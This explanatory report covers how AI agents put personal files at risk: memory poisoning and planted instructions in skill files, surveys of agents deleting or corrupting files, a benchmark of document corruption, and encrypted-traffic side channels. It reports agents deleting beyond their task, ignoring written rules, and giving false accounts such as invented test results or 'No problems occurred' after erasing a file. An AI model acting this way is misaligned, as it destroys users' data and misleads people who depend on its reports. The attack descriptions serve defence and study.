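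Companies are already trying to plant such entries for advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites that opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft said it could no longer reproduce some of the earlier behaviour in Copilot after adding protections. But the later CoSnitch flaw let attackers plant entries in Copilot's memory again. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July.

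In laboratory tests, the success of an attack on an agent's memory depends heavily on what the memory already contains. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who could only chat with an agent got false records into the memory it shared between users in more than 95% of attempts. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on agents whose memory already held genuine records and found it far less effective. Presumably the agents retrieved genuine records into the prompt in place of some false ones, as can happen with documents in an index. If so, an agent that has just started work, with an almost empty memory, would be the easiest to mislead.

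Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tested defences that give each memory a trust score. They had trouble setting the threshold, because a strict one rejected useful memories and a lax one let subtle attacks through. A simpler protection is to record where each entry came from and ask the user before saving anything that came from outside text. Alice can answer "Remember a new address for your accountant, from an email received today?" much more easily than she can find the entry six months later.

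## How do models damage or delete files without an attacker?

An agent can also damage Alice's files when nobody is attacking her. Asked to tidy a folder, it might mistake the only copies of some letters for duplicates and delete them. It might also introduce a wrong amount while making a series of edits she requested to her expense records.

Bug reports and online posts are a good source on how agents damage files by accident, but they can't be used to work out how often it happens. Controlled tests can measure the rate, but only for the tasks they include.

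### What 290 public reports describe

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports, 205, were issues on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and bug reports. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

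Of the 290 reports, the researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (in which someone demonstrated a way to attack), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They first read 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions as they went. They don't report in their description of the method how often the agent's labels matched their own, so the broad proportions are more reliable than the exact counts.

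Of the 207 reported incidents and exploits, 44% were harmful writes, such as agents replacing working code with placeholders or emptying files. Another 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm went beyond the agent's project to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords.

Among users whose reports made clear whether they could recover, 40% permanently lost data (23% lost everything affected and 17% lost part of it). Another 29% recovered with substantial effort, for instance from backups, and 31% recovered easily.

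The agents were poor at noticing the damage they had done. In 68% of the cases with a reported reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21% the agent recognised the damage and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a report can show only that a statement was false, not why the model produced it.

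Users seem to have done much better, since 83% noticed the harm immediately. That figure overstates how often users notice harm, because someone usually has to notice damage before anyone can report it. In the 8% of cases where the affected user never noticed, security researchers reported the harm.

### What went wrong in these cases

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and assigned them to the model, the harness or the user. One report can have several causes, so the rows in this table overlap:

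| Cause | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| **Model, any cause** | **168** |
| Took an action the user didn't intend | 130 |
| Failed to follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Followed a planted instruction (prompt injection) | 21 |
| **Harness, any cause** | **218** |
| A guardrail failed | 147 |
| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| **User, any cause** | **105** |
| Had approved all actions in advance | 80 |
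| Approved a request that didn't show its effects | 31 |

The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 roles per report, so a typical loss has more than one cause. For example, a model may pick the wrong folder when the user has switched off approval requests.

In 76 reports of unintended actions, the model pursued the wrong goal. One user asked Claude Code to reorganise a folder and archive whatever didn't fit a category, but it deleted years of teaching materials. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but did too much. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. In 27 reports, the model knew what to do but misused the tool, for example by misplacing quotation marks in a command, which wiped a whole drive.

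Telling the model to be careful helps less than people might expect. In 38 reports, the model had the instruction but didn't follow it. One agent discarded three days of stored work despite a written rule against it, and wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when solving a problem. In another 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the prompt. When a long session fills the context window, the harness condenses the earlier conversation to make room, which can remove the user's rule. A better model would not fix that, because the rule is missing from its input.

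The harness total of 218 reports is the largest of the three, but it overstates how many cases of damage a better harness would have stopped. The cause counts include the 83 weaknesses, some of which are complaints about too many approval requests or a sandbox that blocked legitimate work. These complaints still matter because annoyed users switch protections off. For example, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system meant to do what these harnesses fail to do, so they had some reason to look for failures in harnesses.

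Blaming the user for an uninformative approval request also seems harsh, since the harness generated it. A person can't tell which files will change from a long command, or from a short one that runs a script they haven't read.

Prompt injection appears in 21 of the 290 reports, about 7%. Most of the reports describe accidents, but this doesn't mean that attacks are the smaller danger, because someone whose files are quietly stolen may never find out.

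### Why the reports can't give a rate

Bug reports can't be used to calculate how often agents damage files, because they don't count the sessions that ended without damage. Coding agents have millions of users, so the 158 confirmed incidents could be nearly all of the serious harm, which would make such harm very rare, or only a tiny fraction of it.

Counts of file damage based on user reports are biased in both directions. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a damaged paragraph, and they can't post about damage they haven't found. Some also blame the wrong program. One developer reported publicly that Claude Code kept discarding unsaved changes to a project, then traced the loss to a tool they had written.

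For the same reason, the counts can't be used to rank the products. Claude Code has more reports than Codex, but it may have had more users in those two years, or users who were more likely to report problems on GitHub.

### When a name leads to the wrong files

Several of the worst losses happened because a file or folder name pointed to something the agent did not expect. On Macs and Linux machines, a tilde (~) is shorthand for the user's home folder, which holds nearly all of their files. One agent in the study by Zhong and colleagues tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home folder instead. In another case, Claude Cowork was moving files stored in Apple's iCloud, which can leave an empty placeholder on the disk while the contents stay on Apple's servers. Cowork copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, losing 110 legal documents.

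A larger loss of this kind happened in September 2026. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*). The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). The developer kept a mirror, or second copy, of the project and asked the agent to update the mirror. The existing script couldn't update it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

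The mirror contained 614 junctions, which work on Windows much like symbolic links to folders. Deleting a junction removes only the link. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script followed the junctions instead of deleting them, and deleted files in the folders they pointed to, which belonged to the live project.

The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. The developer attributes 7,332 of these to the old mirror, which leaves 48,218 from the live project. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records the versions of a project, keeps its history. Normally the developer could have restored the files from that history, and he or she admitted to having no current copy of the project on another machine. The agent reported that it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

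All of this rests on the developer's own account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly". The developer also estimated the number of live files and proposed the explanation involving junctions. That explanation is plausible, because people have written cleanup scripts with the same mistake for decades. SC Media UK describes the project's history as unrecoverable, while Antipov describes it only as damaged.

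Antipov also points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows unless the user installs WSL2, a Linux environment. A sandbox would have helped only if it had kept the agent out of the live project. Many developers let an agent write anywhere in the project because they use it to change the project.

Other companies' agents have similar accidents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes losing about 240 gigabytes of data to Codex, which was running GPT-5.4. The user had redirected the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders to a second drive. The trouble began after they asked Codex to move some downloaded source code to that drive.

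Newer models still cause these losses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August 2026 the model mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that another developer lost a 700 GB home folder the same month while testing safeguards against deletion. Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched that session to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed to the loss.

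### A syllabus and a year of lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote on X that Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law lectures and the current syllabus during a lunch break, according to Карпенко (2026) in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*. Claude's task was to update page numbers. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the deletion to 4 November. Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that Baude also published the conversation and later recovered all the files through Dropbox, a cloud storage service.

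The loss and the recovery are therefore known from Baude's own account, which the published conversation supports. The cause is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes a message in which Claude attributes the deletion to "my own carelessness". This confirms that Claude deleted the files, but it doesn't explain why a page-numbering job involved deleting anything. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, and it can be wrong like any other answer.

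Cross credits the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which keeps earlier versions of files for a time and was out of Claude's reach. A second copy alone might not have been enough, because a synchronised folder normally passes deletions on to the cloud. The developer in the September case also had a version history, but the agent's script could delete the folder it was in.

### Measuring quieter damage

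A wrong amount in a 300-line ledger is harder to notice than a missing syllabus. It may go unnoticed until somebody relies on it, and public reports probably miss most damage of this kind. In April 2026, Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a test that measures such damage in 52 fields of work, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to edit documents repeatedly and checked how much of the content survived.

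Checking an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and producing thousands of those by hand would be very expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its reverse, which they call a round trip. In the accounting example, the model first splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no record of the first, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model does both edits perfectly, the result matches the original, so the original can be used to check the result.

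Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions. The score after *k* interactions is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₖ⸝₂)

Here *s* is the original document, ŝₖ⸝₂ is the document after *k*/2 round trips, and *sim* measures how similar the two are, from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). After 20 interactions, the formula compares the original with the result of the tenth round trip.

Each field has its own measure of similarity, because a general text comparison would miss the differences that matter. For a recipe, the software extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 0.2 kilograms of butter instead of 200 grams doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams to 800 lowers it a lot. A score of 75% therefore means that the document has lost a quarter of its value on this scale through missing or wrong content, not that a quarter of its words are missing.

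The documents were real ones found online, 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it didn't need, as it might after an imperfect search.

After 20 interactions, the best three models scored 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71.5% (GPT-5.4), an average loss of about 25%. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. So a programmer's good experience with an agent is weak evidence that it can handle an accountant's files safely.

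### Does the damage compound?

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip. If it had lost the same share every time, the amount left after ten would have been

0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or about 72%. In fact 80.9% remained. The same calculation for four other models also predicts more damage than occurred:

| Model | After 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Measured after 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
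| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |

The damage accumulates, but at a decreasing rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13.4 points in its first five round trips and 5.7 in the next five.

One likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others. Suppose a model loses 16% of what remains of every fifth document on each round trip and preserves the others perfectly (these numbers are invented). The average score after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the difficult documents are down to about 17%, but the others are still perfect, so the average is 83.5%. Repeated edits may also contribute, because an edit can't destroy the same detail twice. Most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs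 were used more than once.

The damage continues after it slows down. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four OpenAI models, all four kept losing content, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60%.

The table also shows that a short trial can mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored almost the same after one round trip but were nearly 16 points apart after ten.

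Most round trips did little or no harm, but a few did a great deal. Laban and colleagues count a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip as a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% or more of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of test runs had at least one such failure by the end of the first round trip and 38.1% by the end of the tenth. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13.9% and 55.2%. Someone who stops checking after finding the first few edits correct could easily miss a later one that ruins the file.

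Better models also make errors that are harder to see. Weaker models mostly dropped content, such as entries in a ledger. The leading models mostly kept the entries but changed what was in them, which a line count would not reveal.

A second model is not a reliable checker either. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents matched their originals, and compared its ratings with their own scores. The agreement was 0.63, where 1 means that both put the documents in the same order and 0 means no relation. It fell to 0.47 when they excluded documents whose length had changed so much that the damage was obvious. Models used as judges tended to score too high, because a damaged document can still look very similar to the original. Restoring an old version, as LSFS's rollback allows, helps only once someone has noticed the error and worked out when it appeared.

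### Longer files, extra documents and tools

Longer documents made the losses worse. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unneeded documents from the prompt raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.2, edits that restructured a whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting entries into categories, did more damage than local changes. This matters because vendors recommend agents for jobs such as reorganising files.

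In the main test, the models had no tools and wrote out every changed file in full. That gives them many chances to alter a line they should have left alone, so tools that change only the relevant part might be expected to help. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse:

| Model | Without tools, after 20 interactions | With tools |
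| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

Part of the explanation may be that using tools made the models process two to five times as much text. They also often wrote whole files instead of running code that could change them precisely. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10%, so the advantage of tools may grow as models learn to use them.

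This result is weak evidence about commercial products. Laban and colleagues say that their harness was basic, and it lacked the refinements that companies build into Claude Code or Codex. They also left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools help most.

### How far the test applies to real work

The round trip avoids the need to write answer sheets, but it measures two edits at once, so the score can't show whether the model damaged the ledger when splitting it or when merging it. Most people also never ask for the reverse edit. If both edits do equal harm, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 1.6% per edit, half the round-trip figure.

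A model could also score 100% by leaving the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify 12,409 individual edits. It classified 93.8% as full or partial attempts at the task. But it classified 16.7% as only partial, and partial edits are easier to reverse, so some scores may be too high.

Other features of the test could make losses larger or smaller than in office work. Nobody checked the document between edits, whereas an attentive user would catch some errors and ask for corrections. But every instruction was complete and precise, and real requests often are not. The edits also had to be reversible, which rules out ordinary work such as shortening a report or improving its style. The loss of 25% after 20 edits therefore doesn't predict how much of Alice's expense records would be lost.

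These figures describe the models of spring 2026, and scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%. Newer models probably lose less, but rare, large failures can persist even as the average improves. In this test, the better models still had critical failures, though fewer and later, and small errors hardly changed.

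## What does encryption protect in transit and in storage?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It keeps data secret but does little to prevent accidents. For example, encrypting the law professor's lecture notes would not have stopped Claude from deleting them.

Encryption at rest makes stored data unreadable to someone who steals Alice's laptop while it is switched off or takes a disk from a data centre. It doesn't stop a malicious program or a misled agent from reading files on her running laptop, because the operating system decrypts a file for any program with permission to open it.

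Encryption in transit protects data as it travels between machines, on the internet usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS). When a TLS connection starts, Alice's computer and the server agree on an encryption method, the server proves its identity with a digital certificate, and the two set up a shared key (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). TLS then stops people on the same Wi-Fi network, or at her internet provider, from reading the data or changing it unnoticed. LSFS's designers left encryption between their software and the model for future work, but connections to commercial model providers normally use TLS anyway.

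### Where is the tax letter readable?

Suppose Alice's laptop encrypts its disk and she asks a local agent for a summary of her letter, using a model on a provider's servers:

| Where the text is | Who can read it there | Who holds the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On Alice's disk | Programs running under her account | Her laptop |
| In the agent's memory | The agent and any software with enough access | Nobody, because the text is not encrypted |
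| On the way to the provider | Nobody in between | Her laptop and the provider's server |
| On the provider's servers during processing | The provider's software | Nobody, because the text is not encrypted |
| In the provider's logs | Staff and software that the provider authorises | The provider |
| On the way back, as a summary | Nobody in between | Her laptop and the provider's server |
| On her screen and in the session transcript | Alice and programs running under her account | Her laptop |

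The provider has to decrypt a customer's file before an ordinary model can process it, because the model computes with unencrypted text. Special hardware can shield that computation. A provider can truthfully state that it encrypts customers' data in transit and at rest even though its own systems can read all of it.

Another company may handle the readable text on the way. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes AI Gateway, a service that sits between an application and a model provider and modifies the responses passing through it. Cloudflare has to decrypt the responses to modify them, so the text is readable at the gateway even though TLS protects the connection on each side.

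The web page that Alice types into can pass on text too. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) measured what AI chat sites send to third-party trackers, companies that record visitors' behaviour for purposes such as advertising. It found 21 sites that passed on conversation titles and nine that passed on users' exact prompts. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the tracker is the intended recipient of the data. It also doesn't stop a planted instruction from sending a file to an attacker, though it would protect the stolen text in transit.

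### Files that the storage provider can't decrypt

A storage provider can't read an encrypted file if only someone else holds the key. According to Google's *Get started with encrypted files in Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides*, Google encrypts every Drive file in transit and at rest with AES-256, a standard method that nobody is known to have broken. Google controls the keys for ordinary files, so its servers can decrypt them and its assistant, Gemini, can summarise them. Drive also offers encryption with keys that Google doesn't hold.

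Organisations on certain business and education plans can add client-side encryption. Alice's browser then encrypts the letter before uploading it, using a key specific to that file. An outside key service controls a second key, which encrypts the file's key. According to *Google Workspace CSE Resources*, published by Thales, which provides such a service, Google stores only the encrypted file and the encrypted key. When Alice opens the letter, she may have to sign in again, and the key service checks that she is entitled to the key before her browser can decrypt the text.

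Google states that Gemini can't act on client-side encrypted files. Administrators can also keep Gemini away from a file by forbidding the user to download, copy or print it, but this works only if Google's software applies the rule correctly. Microsoft's software failed to apply a comparable rule to Copilot in early 2026. The same mistake at Google would not expose a client-side encrypted file, because Google's servers don't have the key.

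Customers lose several features when they use client-side encryption. Google's *Client-side encryption FAQ* states that the company can't scan files encrypted this way for malware, search their contents or apply data loss prevention rules to their text. Only one person can edit a file at a time. File titles remain unencrypted, so a title such as "Tax debt 2026" still reveals what a letter is about.

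Google's help page for Drive users describes client-side encrypted files as encrypted "from end to end", but its FAQ for administrators distinguishes client-side from end-to-end encryption. With end-to-end encryption, users' own devices create the keys, and administrators can't control them. With client-side encryption, the keys come from a service that the organisation controls, so the organisation can cut off a user's access and decrypt files it exports. Alice's employer can therefore read the letter, although Google can't.

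Client-side encryption stops protecting a file once the user's device decrypts it. Google warns that browser extensions with enough permissions may be able to read and steal an encrypted file once the user opens it. According to Google's *Client-side encryption user experience overview*, Drive stores a readable copy if the user decrypts a file into a folder that synchronises with Drive. Gemini could then presumably use that copy. A local agent with access to the folder could also send the text to its provider.

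### Why can packet sizes reveal words?

TLS hides the contents of a message but not its length or timing. The encryption methods that it commonly uses add only a fixed amount to each piece of data:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The ciphertext, or encrypted data, is longer than the plaintext, or original data, by a constant C, so its length reveals the length of the plaintext. For most websites this reveals little about individual words. But a language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and many services stream the response, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. In Cloudflare's example, the model wrote "Portugal" as several tokens. The packet for "Port" had a length of 95 and the packet for "ug" had a length of 93. Subtracting C, which is 91 here, shows that the tokens have four letters and two.

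A list of word lengths still fits a huge number of texts. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", which a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun can complete in nearly 800,000 ways. To narrow the choice, they trained a language model to turn word lengths into sentences. They gave it the sentences it had already guessed, along with sample answers from the assistant under attack, because assistants tend to repeat their phrasing. The method accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%.

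Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. They also pointed out that an attacker can't tell which reconstructions are right. The 27% figure is now out of date, because *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that changes at several providers have since made the method ineffective.

### Whisper Leak and the problem of rare topics

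In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could tell that an encrypted conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. This is easier than reconstructing the text. They wrote 100 versions of a question on that topic with a model's help and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, keeping 20 versions of the question aside for testing.

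They measured success by precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the results at every level of strictness into one score, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

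In real traffic, hardly anyone is asking about money laundering. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

where *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of other conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. A classifier that catches half of the target conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others has a precision of 0.5 / (0.5 + 10), or about 5%. Nineteen out of 20 people it flags have done nothing of interest to the observer.

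McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio. For 17 models, the classifier could catch 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. When it caught 50%, precision stayed at 100% for eight models and fell to 10.5% for four. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about a sensitive subject.

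The projected 100% precision is less certain than it sounds. A precision of 10.5% at 50% recall corresponds, by the formula, to one false alarm in about 2,340 conversations. That is a fifth of the Quora questions, so if McDonald and Bar Or tested on a fifth of them, a single false alarm would lower the projection from 100% to 10.5%. A test of that size can't establish that a classifier would raise no false alarms in 10,000 conversations, and they advise a conservative reading themselves. But accuracy improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than they did.

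The test used short questions about one topic, without files. An observer who trained a classifier on questions about tax debts might learn that Alice had asked such a question, but would not learn the amount in her letter.

### Padding, batching and their costs

Providers can disguise the sizes by padding each piece of a streamed response with a varying number of random characters. Cloudflare began doing this in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues contacted it. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral used padding. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

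Batching sends several tokens together. Before the disclosure, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash already sent about 55 at a time, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku six and Alibaba's Qwen models between four and five. McDonald and Bar Or think that these companies probably did so for efficiency or a smoother display. A third method mixes fake packets with the real ones. The researchers tested all three on GPT-4o-mini, a model for which the countermeasures worked relatively badly:

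| Countermeasure | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, despite a score of 92.9%. This is plausible because the topic is rare. Claude 3 Haiku scored 91.2% in the original test, but at the 10,000 to 1 ratio, precision was only 2.3% when the classifier caught a tenth of the target conversations, or about 40 false alarms for each correct detection. The protection is weaker against an observer who already suspects a few people and watches only them.

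OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, part of its developer documentation, states that padding is on by default but that developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

A provider's padding may not protect traffic all the way to the user. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Many other products, potentially including file assistants, receive text from a provider and then stream it to the user from their own servers. If they send it token by token without padding, an observer near the user can see the original traffic pattern. In a test with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a classifier picked the right topic out of ten for 92% of medical conversations and 89% of legal ones. For traffic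 directly from the GPT-4o API, which batched tokens, the figures were 73% and 81%.

### What leaked in 2026

Traffic can also reveal what kind of job a model is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Using only the sizes and timing of response packets, a classifier sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising and writing code, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The size of a request can also reveal a summarising job, even if the response is padded. The typical summarising request was 1,388 bytes long, while the typical request in every other category was under 300 bytes, presumably because people paste in the text they want summarised.

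In another experiment, teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs and analysing contracts. A classifier using all the features of their recorded traffic identified the task about 85% of the time. Without any information about sizes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Padding alone therefore can't prevent the leak, because timing and the pattern of calls also reveal information about the task.

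These figures come from conditions that favoured the classifier. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, and the classifier had a complete list of possible answers and the start and end of each exchange. They did not test the padding that commercial providers use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers, adds that traffic analysis needs a classifier for each agent and provider and can't show which user or program was responsible.

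An attacker may be able to make an agent's encrypted traffic easier to recognise by influencing the agent. *SkillWatermark* describes planting instructions in a file that teaches an agent a task. The instructions make the agent's traffic form patterns that an eavesdropper can recognise. The agent doesn't have to contact the attacker's server, so blocking unapproved addresses would not help.

Microsoft advises users worried about eavesdroppers to use a virtual private network (VPN), which adds another layer of encryption, or to turn streaming off where the service allows it. Without streaming, the answer arrives all at once, and an observer can measure only its total size and how long it took. The wait would be annoying in a chat, but it matters little for an agent that summarises Alice's letters in the background.

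## Can a model process a file its operator cannot read?

Four approaches let a model summarise Alice's tax letter without giving the provider readable text. A trusted execution environment decrypts the letter only inside protected hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on the letter while it stays encrypted. Secure multi-party computation splits the letter between several machines so that none can read it alone. Alice can also run the model on her own device, without sending the letter to anyone.

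The speeds and sizes below come from tests published up to November 2026. A GPU is the type of chip that does most of a language model's calculations.

| Approach | Whom Alice must trust | Speed | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip makers, whoever approves the software, and anyone who can touch the machine | 1% to 17% slower with most setups, 30% to 40% with poor settings | 397 billion parameters |
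| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody with the text, but the server has to calculate honestly | 25 seconds to process about 100 words on eight GPUs, before writing anything | 8 billion |
| Multi-party computation | The companies running the machines not to combine what they hold | About half a minute to 14 minutes per token | 13 billion |
| Her own device | The device and the software on it | No cost for encryption, but the device may be slow | Whatever fits in its memory |

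### How does a trusted execution environment handle the letter?

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a common arrangement, which combines Intel's protected virtual machines, called TDX, with a protected mode on NVIDIA's GPUs. A request to such a system goes roughly as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that leads back to the chip maker. This is the attestation. The GPU supplies a second one.
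2. Alice's device checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the versions it accepts. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
3. Her device and the protected environment agree on a key, using a public key that the attestation vouches for. The device encrypts the letter with it, so the operator's other servers can pass the letter on but can't open it.
4. The environment decrypts the letter and runs the model. The hardware encrypts the main memory and the traffic to and between the GPUs, with keys that the operator's own software never has.
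5. The environment encrypts the summary and returns it to Alice's device.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If an approved program saves every letter to a log, its attestation is still valid. Somebody therefore has to inspect the program, and Alice's device has to refuse any program that nobody has inspected.

### Apple's and Google's services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too complex for the model on a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the service must use a person's data only to answer the request. Nobody else may see the data, including Apple's staff, and nothing may remain afterwards, even in a log. If this works as described, Apple has no stored copy of the data to hand over to a court.

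Apple also requires that its engineers have no special access to running servers, that an attacker can't single out one user, and that outsiders can check the software. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) explains how PCC combines attestation, public records of the software, and anonymous authorisation, which lets a server confirm that a request is legitimate without learning who sent it.

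Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's comment on Apple's original design, calls it far better than many existing ones. It also says the promise to retain nothing could not hold if Apple trained models there as well, though Apple's description mentions only running them. The comment is based on the published design, not on a test of the working service.

In 2026 Apple extended PCC from its own data centres to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, so Google runs the machines but doesn't decide what runs on them. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect and keeps a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. For parts that could leak user data, it requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors.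 Apple was still phasing in all the protections during a preview in summer 2026.

Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a similar service of the same name, used on Pixel phones for suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and for summaries of voice recordings in more languages. The service uses AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE) for work on ordinary processors. The language models run on Google's own AI chips, on a hardened platform that Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". Since Google designs those chips, writes the software and runs the data centres, Alice has to trust one company for nearly everything.

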